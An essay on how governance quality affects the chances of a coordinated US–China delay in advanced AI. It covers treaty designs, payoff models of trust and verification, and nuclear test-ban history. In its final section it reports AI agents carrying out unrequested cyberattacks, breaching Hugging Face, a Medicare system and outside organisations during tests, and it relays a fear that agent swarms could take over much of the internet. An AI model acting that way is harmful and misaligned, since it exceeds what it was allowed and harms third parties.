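# How the Quality of Governance Affects the Chances of a Coordinated Delay in Advanced AI

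## The claim and the terms it needs

A small number of companies and state projects, called frontier developers, build the most capable AI models of their time. Most of them work in the United States or China. Several aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Many researchers, and some of the executives in charge, think that building it too early could end in catastrophe. Others worry about the earlier arrival of transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. One possible response is a coordinated delay, an arrangement under which two or more states slow, cap or stop the development of the most capable AI at the same time.

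A country that halts AI development alone gains little time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both halted but enforced nothing on anyone else, the next most advanced country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

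The claim is that better-governed societies would find it easier to agree on, enforce and maintain a coordinated delay in advanced AI. Because the claim is comparative, it could be true even though no present government has arranged a delay, and a single success by a well-run state would not be enough to prove it.

Someone can accept the claim and still oppose delay. Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that if only the interests of people now alive count, even a perfectly run delay should last a few years at most. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives more weight to future generations. He assumes a 0.75% yearly chance that a living person dies and a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI ruins civilisation. On those figures, another year of delay must reduce the risk from AI that its makers cannot control by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage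 point to be worthwhile. Bostrom and Carlsmith both assume that the delay works, so their calculations don't show which states could make one work.

The claim also does not depend on democracy being good in itself. Someone who values free elections for their own sake could still find that elections make a ten-year promise harder to keep.

### What counts as governance quality

Governance quality here means how liberal, legitimate and capable a state's institutions are. Liberal institutions limit those in power through free elections, a free press, independent courts and protected rights. An authority is legitimate when the people it governs accept its right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, including against powerful firms and local officials.

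A government can be tightly checked by courts and elections but have little capacity to enforce rules, or the reverse. In February 2020 judges in Malawi annulled a presidential election and ordered a new one, which the sitting president lost. Few courts have checked an executive so firmly, yet Malawi is among the poorest countries in the world and relies on foreign donors for much of its public spending. In a coordinated delay, its judges could hold the government to a treaty, but the government might lack the inspectors to apply it. China's government can make very large companies comply at short notice, and no court or election can remove its leaders. It could close a data centre in a day, but if it only claimed to have done so, nobody inside the country could safely contradict it.

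Legitimacy is the hardest of these to observe. Elections are an unreliable sign of it, because an unelected government may be widely accepted and an elected one can lose acceptance within a year. Surveys of trust are also unreliable where people have reason to be careful about what they tell an interviewer.

More of each can hurt a delay as well as help it. Elections may create an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. But they also replace leaders, and Carlsmith lists changes of political leadership among the reasons a party might pull out. A veto player, a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy, can protect an existing delay but can also stop one from starting. A capable state is better placed both to resist regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator by the industry it is meant to control, and to hide a breakout,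 a secret or sudden resumption of forbidden development.

### What the indices measure

Two sets of figures dominate comparisons of this kind. The Liberal Democracy Index comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines two lower-level indices:

- an electoral index, which covers freedom of association, freedom of expression, clean elections, the share of people with the vote, and whether officials hold power through election;
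- a liberal index, which covers equality before the law and individual liberty, and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

V-Dem asks several country experts to rate each point that calls for judgement. A statistical model then adjusts for the fact that some experts mark more harshly than others. With *E* for the electoral index and *C* for the liberal one, the formula is:

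Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × *E*^1.585 + 0.25 × *C* + 0.5 × *E*^1.585 × *C*

The last term, which has half the weight, multiplies the two parts together, so strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. The exponent lowers middling electoral scores, so a score of 0.5 counts as a third. A state that scores 0.5 on both parts therefore gets about 0.29 overall.

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are broader and score six aspects of governance separately: voice and accountability, political stability and absence of violence, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law, and control of corruption. The Bank combines dozens of existing surveys and expert ratings, giving more weight to sources that tend to agree with one another. On the scale it has used for most of the series, the world average is zero and nearly all countries fall between −2.5 and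 2.5. Each estimate has a margin of error, often wide enough to make small differences in rank meaningless.

On V-Dem's index, Germany and the United Kingdom score in the upper range and China close to the bottom, while the United States has declined since the mid-2010s. The World Bank ranks China near the bottom for voice and accountability but above the world's midpoint for government effectiveness. The three Western states are above the midpoint on both. The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, are thus a mixed pair, meaning that one is a liberal democracy and the other is not. V-Dem's index alone would show a wide gap between them, but not that both governments can carry out policy.

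Neither source measures legitimacy directly. Government effectiveness is also only a rough proxy for what a delay requires, because it reflects views of public services and the civil service in general. A state can provide good public services without employing anyone who understands how AI models are trained.

### Two designs for a delay

Two recent proposals show what governments would have to do. The stricter one is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. It limits the training of AI models by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow training below 10^22 without approval. It would also ban further training of an existing model if that training used more than 10^23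 FLOP. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, would have exceeded them, since its training took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

States would enforce the limits by locating existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and housing any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full capacity, they would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a violator who stayed under the cluster limit would make slow progress.

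Chip limits become less effective over time, though. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, which means a state has to watch people as well as machines. There are fairly few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have some 5,000 researchers, and that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. States would have to find out what they were working on through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary spying.

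All this is verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the arrangement by consensus. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites, would also require consensus, so as drafted either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each country would also run its own intelligence effort, and verification would depend heavily on that work. Penalties would escalate from sanctions to sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

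Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist, and they sketch what they call a hypothetical staged start. The first stage would include a joint declaration by the two heads of state, a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and some early tracking of chips. The second would add secure channels between officials, yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. In the third, the two sides would negotiate binding limits and test methods for checking them. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problem and then building superintelligence using that solution, perhaps decades later.

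Plan A is looser and has an end date. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on its release in July. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote it, is known for an earlier and gloomier forecast. It recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives the timetable: a deal in 2029, a stop in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and a restart in 2040. During the stop, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

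Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, set out its principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Before the stop, AI progress would continue at roughly its historical pace, because the deal would forbid runaway progress through AI systems automating AI research. Frontier training centres would publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Several companies in several countries would reach comparable levels. If the deal collapsed, computing power built since it began would be destroyed, for example with kill switches the rival controls.

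The two designs would depend on different institutions. Scher and colleagues' design needs states that can stop certain research and detect it when it is done in secret. Plan A needs states that will let outsiders read about what their most valuable companies are doing, and it benefits most if people outside government are free to read this information and object. A capable autocracy might find it easier to ban research than to allow that disclosure.

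Gan also tests deals like Plan A with a model. In it, computing power keeps growing while development is stopped, so each month a secret breakout would take less time and the other side would have less time to respond. In the worked example, a voluntary deal lasts 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, while Plan A's stop lasts 60. The inputs are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the gap is better evidence of how demanding the terms must be than of when a real deal would fail. The model's two countries differ in their chips and rate of progress, but they have no courts, parties or voters. Governance could affect the result only by changing one of the model's quantities, such as the cost of monitoring or the speed of a government's response.

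### Who holds the claim and who doubts it

Few people have explicitly argued that better governance makes a coordinated delay more likely. Carlsmith comes closest, remarking that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be holding AI back quite a lot already. He would expect a delay of several years with ideal coordination. This is limited support, because a society that coordinates well will, almost by definition, find a coordinated delay easier, and he leaves open whether elections, courts or a strong civil service would produce that coordination.

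His more useful point is that governments can restrain competing companies more easily than competing countries can restrain each other. Within one country, he thinks, a regulator that takes no part in the race could read each company's case for the safety of its next system and refuse permission if the case was poor. States already do this for aircraft and nuclear power, and he is comparatively hopeful that they could do it for AI. Rival countries have no such neutral body. The United States would assume that any secrets it showed to an international inspectorate with Chinese staff had reached the Chinese government, and better government in Washington would not remove that suspicion.

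Carlsmith also doubts that any regime could last for decades. Using an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, he calculates that an outsider with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years if the leader made no further progress. He still thinks a large coalition could hold for a few years, perhaps decently longer. He also worries that democracies might lose their lead by regulating themselves while authoritarian states did not. Good institutions would then produce restraint within some countries without producing a coordinated delay between countries.

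In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill sees two obstacles to slowing an "intelligence explosion", the rapid advance that could follow once AI improves AI: each side has an incentive to cheat, and laws against better software are hard to enforce. His reason for hope is that the leaders of both the United States and China would want to go slower, since people who already hold power have little reason to risk a new order. That argument applies equally to autocratic and democratic leaders. In the same essay, he recommends preventing autocracy as a separate way to keep humanity's options open, but he doesn't argue that less autocracy would bring more delay.

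Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, comes closer to describing a mechanism. Grace argues that coordination doesn't require a world government or even a treaty. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand, because it is in almost nobody's interest and people are well enough informed to know it. If superintelligence is dangerous to whoever builds it, a society that keeps itself well informed might avoid building it for the same reason. But in Grace's real cases, countries with many kinds of government showed similar restraint. They have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification of people, without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. These cases make delaying AI look easier than it is, because no industry of comparable size was pressing for human cloning.

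Scher and colleagues do not rely on the link. They design for parties that distrust each other, take the two powers as they are, and expect political will to follow once leaders understand the danger. The most direct argument for a liberal institution is in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario. A critic wanted legal penalties for researchers who spread new discoveries. Someone defending the plan replied that such limits on speech would probably damage the public's ability to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims. The argument is good, but it was made in passing, and neither side offered evidence.

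So the link is mostly assumed. None of these writers compares well-governed states with badly governed ones, and no two states have yet delayed AI together, so the evidence has to come from older treaties and the AI policies of single states. A known selection effect distorts the treaty evidence, because states often join treaties whose terms they would have followed anyway.

To take part in a coordinated delay, a government has to recognise the danger, control its own developers, make promises that a rival can believe, accept inspection, and keep the public's consent for as long as the delay lasts. It could be good at some of these and bad at others.

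## The bargain between rivals and where governance enters it

A coordinated delay requires two governments to hold back, though neither can be certain that the other will. Sceptics often argue that if one country doesn't build advanced AI, its rival will, and that would be worse. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In this standard case from game theory, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. If AI development works this way, two rational governments will both rush ahead.

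*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) A state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how intense the rivalry is. Under this formula, a state that pauses alone always loses security. The justification is that a stronger opponent is an immediate threat, while loss of control over AI lies in the future. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so its design guarantees that racing comes out best.

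Carlsmith thinks the situation may be closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter should do whatever they expect the other to do, so hunting the stag together and chasing hares separately are both stable outcomes, though both hunters prefer the stag.

Carlsmith uses hypothetical risks to show how this could apply to AI. Suppose a government believes that human extinction is 50% likely if it builds superintelligence first and 60% likely if its rival does. If the rival is going to rush, the government has good reason to rush as well, since coming first lowers the risk and gives it a better position if humanity survives. But suppose slow development by both would cut the risk to 10%. If the rival holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and a better position may not be worth that. Each side would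 then want to hold back as long as it expected the other to.

In such a game, two governments that expect each other to defect will both defect, and each will think the outcome proved it right. Carlsmith claims that nobody should assume from the start that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, though he does not claim that the real incentives favour slowing down.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, derive the same game from an assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival that foresaw this advantage might attack the data centres before the work was finished. The developers might also lose control of a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overturn their own country's government. A state that faces these dangers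 even when it wins should prefer that nobody race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: neither side races, only one's own side races, both race, and only the rival races. Their ranking also depends on the winner facing substantial risks.

### A worked example

Carlsmith leaves open how much each surviving world is worth, and the choice depends on it. The values here are assumptions added to his risks. For one government, a surviving world that it leads is worth 1, a world led by the rival 0.4, a shared world 0.7, and extinction nothing. If both sides rush, each comes first half the time. Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the surviving world gives the government's payoffs:

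| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| **Government rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.33 |

If the rival holds back, the government gains 0.13 by holding back too. If the rival rushes, it loses 0.17 by holding back. This is a stag hunt, and the right choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival complies. Restraint pays if

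0.63*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.50*p* + 0.33(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 0.13*p* ≥ 0.17(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 0.17/0.30, or about 57%. That is the trust threshold.

If the rival sees its own position in the same way, each government must think the other is at least 57% likely to comply. The deal fails if either is less confident than that, so good governance on one side is not enough.

Other payoffs give very different thresholds. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, both racing 1, and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to comply. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But they assume mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a race, whereas in the worked example it is worth less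 than twice as much.

In a much less encouraging case from the same paper, the United States puts its own chance of losing control of superintelligence at 10%. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control. It should then build. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10%, which amounts to 90% trust. Most of the difference between 11% and 90% comes from how bad a rival's victory is assumed to be. In the worked example, a government that gave a rival-led world no value because it feared an authoritarian victor would need about 66% trust.

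### What the rival's government has to get right

A rival complies only if its government intends to comply, that government can control its developers, and its successors keep the deal. The probability of compliance is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, provided that each estimate is conditional on the earlier ones being met. Suppose a government deciding whether to accept the deal estimates its rival's chances at 90% for intention, 80% for control and 90% for succession. The product is 65%, which is above the 57% threshold. If the estimate for control falls to 60%, the product falls to 49% and the deal fails, even though the rival's leaders are as sincere as before.

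Governance quality affects the bargain mainly through these probabilities. Whether a government can control its AI companies depends on state capacity and on whether the regulator can resist capture by them. Whether its leader intends to comply depends more on audience costs and other constraints on the leader, and whether the next leader will comply depends on how often leaders change. Elections may therefore raise the estimated probability that the current leader intends to comply while lowering the estimated probability that the agreement survives a change of leader.

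A rival with a 0.8 chance of meeting each of the three conditions has only a 51% chance of complying, so a state can be fairly reliable in every respect and still fall short. Long delays make this worse because governments change more than once. If intention and control stay at 0.9 and 0.8, and each new government has a 0.9 chance of keeping the deal, the rival's chance of complying is 58% after two changes of government, which is still enough, but 52% after three, which is not.

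Nobody has measured these probabilities for any state, and the bargain depends on each side's estimate of the other's. A government that firmly controls its companies and fully intends to comply might still gain little from either if its rival cannot see how it makes decisions. The institutions that make control easy, such as a ruling party that nobody can challenge, may also make a government's intentions harder to read.

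Formal models tend to treat each state as a single rational player, which leaves out its domestic politics. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) list this among the limits of their model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They point out that an American governing party also has to compete at home, with a presidential election every four years, and that its short-term interest can conflict with the country's long-term interest.

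*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models distrust between two firms, though they say the model may also apply to countries. Further development of the technology raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm knows the other might be a type that never stops, and trust is the probability that it is not. For a pair of countries, that type could include a government that is willing to stop but unable to make its companies do so, because an outsider might not be able to tell it from one that is unwilling.

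Trust in the model has three zones:

- With low trust, the firms always race until disaster.
- With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster, and either outcome is stable.
- With high trust, two rational firms might still race forever, but the probability shrinks with the square of the odds that a firm is rational.

The boundaries between the zones are at trust levels of about 9% and 17%, using the paper's illustrative figures and assuming that news of a stop takes two periods to arrive on average. Both are far below the 57% in the worked example. Much of the difference comes from the model's assumptions that disaster comes quickly if the firms continue, and that once both have stopped, the danger ends while profits from existing technology continue. A government that expected to give up more by stopping would need more trust.

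### Catching a breach in time

A government that can detect cheating needs less trust in its rival. Suppose it catches half of all breaches in time and responds by returning to the race. Its expected payoff when the rival cheats rises from 0.16 to 0.245, halfway to the 0.33 of an open race. Misplaced trust now lowers its payoff by 0.085 instead of 0.17, and the threshold falls to 0.085/0.215, or about 40%. The rival with weak control of its developers, at 0.49, is now above the threshold, so detection has made up for some of the state capacity it lacks.

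That calculation counts only the rival's breaches. If the rival would also catch half of the government's breaches, cheating would be worth 0.415 instead of 0.50. The threshold would then fall to about 28%, so a government that both demands and accepts inspection can make a deal with a less reliable partner.

Gan starts from the harder assumption that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. A country caught cheating in time ends up in an open race. Gan calculates that a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. The threat to race in response is credible because the deceived country prefers racing, at 1.0, to waiting, at 0.6. It also has to act in time, which becomes harder as growing computing power reduces the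 time a breakout takes. Even then, detection does not guarantee a deal, because a race between both countries is also stable.

Faster detection can even do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting for that confirmation. With the paper's figures again, cutting the average delay from 2 periods to 1.25 raises the lower boundary of the intermediate zone from about 9% to 11% and lowers the upper boundary from about 17% to 13%. Two firms with 10% trust could stop together under the slower system but not under the faster one. A much faster system would let them stop together again, because a firm could then safely stop first. Fudenberg and Koh thus give a reason to doubt that every improvement in monitoring helps, at least where trust is already low.

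### When trust is not enough

In the worked example, the shared world was worth 0.7. If it is worth only 0.55, mutual restraint yields 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, just under the 0.50 from rushing alone. The government would then rush even if it were certain that the rival would comply, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. But even a 3% chance of being found out and provoking an open race would make restraint the better choice.

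A government might put a low value on the shared world because it expected the rival to dominate it, or because it disliked the international institutions that came with it. The bargain can also fail if a delay does too little for safety. If the shared world were again valued at 0.7, but slow development cut the extinction risk only to 30% instead of 10%, mutual restraint would be worth 0.49. That would be too little to make the bargain worthwhile, even if the rival were certain to comply.

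Roussel and colleagues map out more of these cases. Each state in their model chooses to pause or to race, and a winner that has raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. They measure the cost of that catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they illustrate. Their formulas then give these results:

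- If the catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on trust.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Diplomacy and reliable institutions can therefore change the outcome only in the middle range. A pause is also harder to agree between unequal states, because the leader can accept one while the other still sees a chance to overtake. As the gap widens, the loss at which the trailing state would join a pause rises towards 4.2 times the benefit of a safe win. Good government in the leading state would not change this threshold.

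The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper's thresholds depend on the 15% risk and on treating the race as a single decision.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern when two firms can change speed at any time instead of deciding once. Safety research advances steadily, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of it. When the danger is low, the firms only race. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, and when it is high, only pacing is. Patience and faster progress on safety both favour pacing, but racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that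 cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted the losses to society. This suggests a second way for governance to affect the bargain. A government that answers to its population might give those losses more weight than one that answers to a few companies or a small ruling group, and so might want the delay more. The model contains no governments, so it does not test this.

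Carlsmith also allows that restraint can be the only rational choice. If two rushed projects can each cause a catastrophe, joining the race adds to the risk the rival has already created. The worked example assumes an average extinction risk of 55% when both rush. That risk would have to exceed about 77% before a government did better by letting the rival rush alone.

### Governments that do not believe in the danger

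All these calculations assume that both governments take the risk seriously. Carlsmith warns that a government that dismisses the risk will rush whatever others do. It would not even prefer that everyone slow down, so its situation is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a government puts the extinction risk at 1% regardless of who builds superintelligence or how slowly, and values the surviving worlds as in the original example. Rushing while its rival holds back is worth 0.99 to it, and holding back while its rival rushes is worth about 0.40. Mutual restraint and an open race are both worth 0.69. The government therefore rushes whatever its rival does, and if it sees any disadvantage in waiting for the benefits of AI, it prefers an open race to an agreement to hold back.

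In each round of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players face what game theorists call Deadlock. Two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each, and two who both develop safely get 1 each. If only one develops unsafely, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. On these payoffs alone, players have no reason to develop safely. But unsafe play also builds up a risk over the rounds, and once the maximum risk passes about 13%, two safe players can expect more in total than two unsafe ones. A player who dismissed that risk would still see the game as Deadlock.

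The intention estimate in the trust calculation would be lower if a rival's leaders might privately think the danger is imaginary. If there is a one-in-three chance that they do, and they would comply only if they believed in the danger, intention cannot exceed 0.67. With control at 0.8 and succession at 0.9, the probability of compliance is then at most 48%, below the original threshold of 57%. It may be impossible to tell from public statements whether the leaders believe in the danger, since leaders who don't could still sign an agreement in the hope that the other side would slow down.

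The threat of returning to a race would not deter such a government. It values the race at least as much as the agreement, so being caught would leave it no worse off than complying.

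## Recognising the danger and wanting a delay

A government won't want a delay unless it is convinced of the danger. The scientists and engineers who work on a technology are usually the first to notice a new hazard. They have to be free to tell others, and outsiders have to be able to check what they say. Those in power also need a reason to act before the harm arrives.

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument that open societies do this better. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he claimed that no substantial famine has happened in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The government learns from newspapers where people are going hungry, and voters punish it if it lets people starve. China had neither safeguard during the famine of 1958–61, which killed close to 30 million people by Sen's figures. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and at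 the worst point the leadership believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did.

Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, described a related problem in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more power a ruler has to punish people, the more reason they have to hide their views, so a feared ruler cannot tell who supports him. Wintrobe was writing about political loyalty, but fear can also stop people from reporting other bad news. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness that resembled SARS. Police reprimanded him four days later, and the Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January 2020.

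Once they had, governments everywhere knew, and many with a free press still did little for weeks. Sen also saw that a free press does less about slow harms. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze estimated that India's higher ordinary death rate meant more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused. Newspapers covered famine well because it was sudden and visible, unlike chronic hunger. Losing control of an AI system might be sudden, but newspapers may have little to show their readers while there is still time to prevent it.

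### Voters and prevention

Sen's argument also depends on voters caring about prevention, and Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) found evidence that they don't. It compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the vote for the president's party in elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

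Voters would be harder to persuade to support a coordinated delay than a flood wall. They would feel its downsides, such as later medical advances and slower growth, straight away, and if it worked, they would not see the disaster it had prevented. But few voters hear about a county's preparedness grant, while most would hear about a national argument over AI. The study is a good reason to doubt that elections alone will get governments to take preventive action, but it doesn't show that voters ignore a danger they have heard a lot about.

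### Fallout and the test ban

The public did hear a lot about the dangers of nuclear testing. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, played down the danger, but it could not hide the evidence because independent scientists could measure fallout in rain and milk. In a 1957 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans said they would stop testing if other countries did. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

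Elections had less effect. Adlai Stevenson proposed an end to hydrogen bomb tests in his 1956 presidential campaign and lost heavily to Dwight Eisenhower, though he would probably have lost anyway. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt, just after finishing a large series of tests. Eisenhower himself offered to suspend tests later that year, and the United States and Britain stopped at the end of October after completing their own series. Apart from Soviet tests in the first days of November, none of the three tested again until September 1961.

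The famous St Louis baby-tooth survey cannot explain the moratorium on nuclear tests, because it started after the moratorium began and its first results appeared after the moratorium collapsed. At most it helped with the treaty that followed. A citizens' group began the survey in December 1958 by asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth, and eventually collected some 300,000. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs like calcium and builds into teeth and bones. The first results, which the physician Louise Reiss published in November 1961, showed strontium-90 levels rising in children born during the early 1950s.

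Soviet scientists understood fallout too. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually cause about 10,000 deaths or serious illnesses. The authorities let him publish on the subject in 1958, when it suited their case against Western tests. In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. Sakharov passed him a note warning that resuming tests would help the United States and damage the test-ban talks. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev told him at dinner, in front of everyone, to leave politics to the politicians. Testing resumed on 1 September, and Sakharov had no newspaper or opposition party to turn to.

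American opinion did not consistently favour restraint either. That July, while the moratorium still held, Gallup found that the public favoured resuming American tests by two to one.

The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowing them underground. Public pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union signed without facing any comparable protest at home. Both superpowers had other reasons to sign: they had just finished large test series, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened their leaders, and they hoped to make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters much more credit in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997). The two explanations are partly compatible, since Soviet leaders courted foreign opinion,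 which gave them some reason to respond to protests in the West.

Private advice may also have mattered. Sakharov recalled that in 1962 he urged the minister in charge of the weapons programme to leave underground tests out of the treaty, because they had blocked a deal. The idea was not new, and nobody can say how much his support mattered. But although Khrushchev had rebuked him in 1961, Sakharov could still reach the government once its interests had changed. In the United States, the public partly followed its leaders. Firm support for the treaty rose from about half in polls in July 1963 to around 80% by September, after President Kennedy had campaigned for it.

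Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty than before it. Most protesters had objected to fallout, and the treaty ended most of it, but weapons development continued with underground tests. Public pressure therefore explains the ban on atmospheric tests better than it explains any restraint in the arms race. A similar bargain on AI might address visible harms by restricting data centres or protecting some jobs, without limiting the training of more capable models.

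### Warnings from inside the companies

Outsiders cannot measure what happens inside an AI company the way they could measure strontium from nuclear tests in milk, so they depend on the company or its staff to tell them. In 2024, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, had written that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

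Two years later, in late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, this time including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that the world did not yet have those tools (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. More than 1,200 people had signed within days. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among them that it was too risky for any company to slow down alone.

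Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, giving two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

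Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Only his third step would amount to a coordinated delay. His follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

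The public learned about the incidents behind these warnings at very different speeds. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems within days, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI knew for months before the public did that one of its agents had breached a system belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. A free press can do little with an incident that only the company knows about. News gets out faster if the victim can detect the attack and has no reason to hide it.

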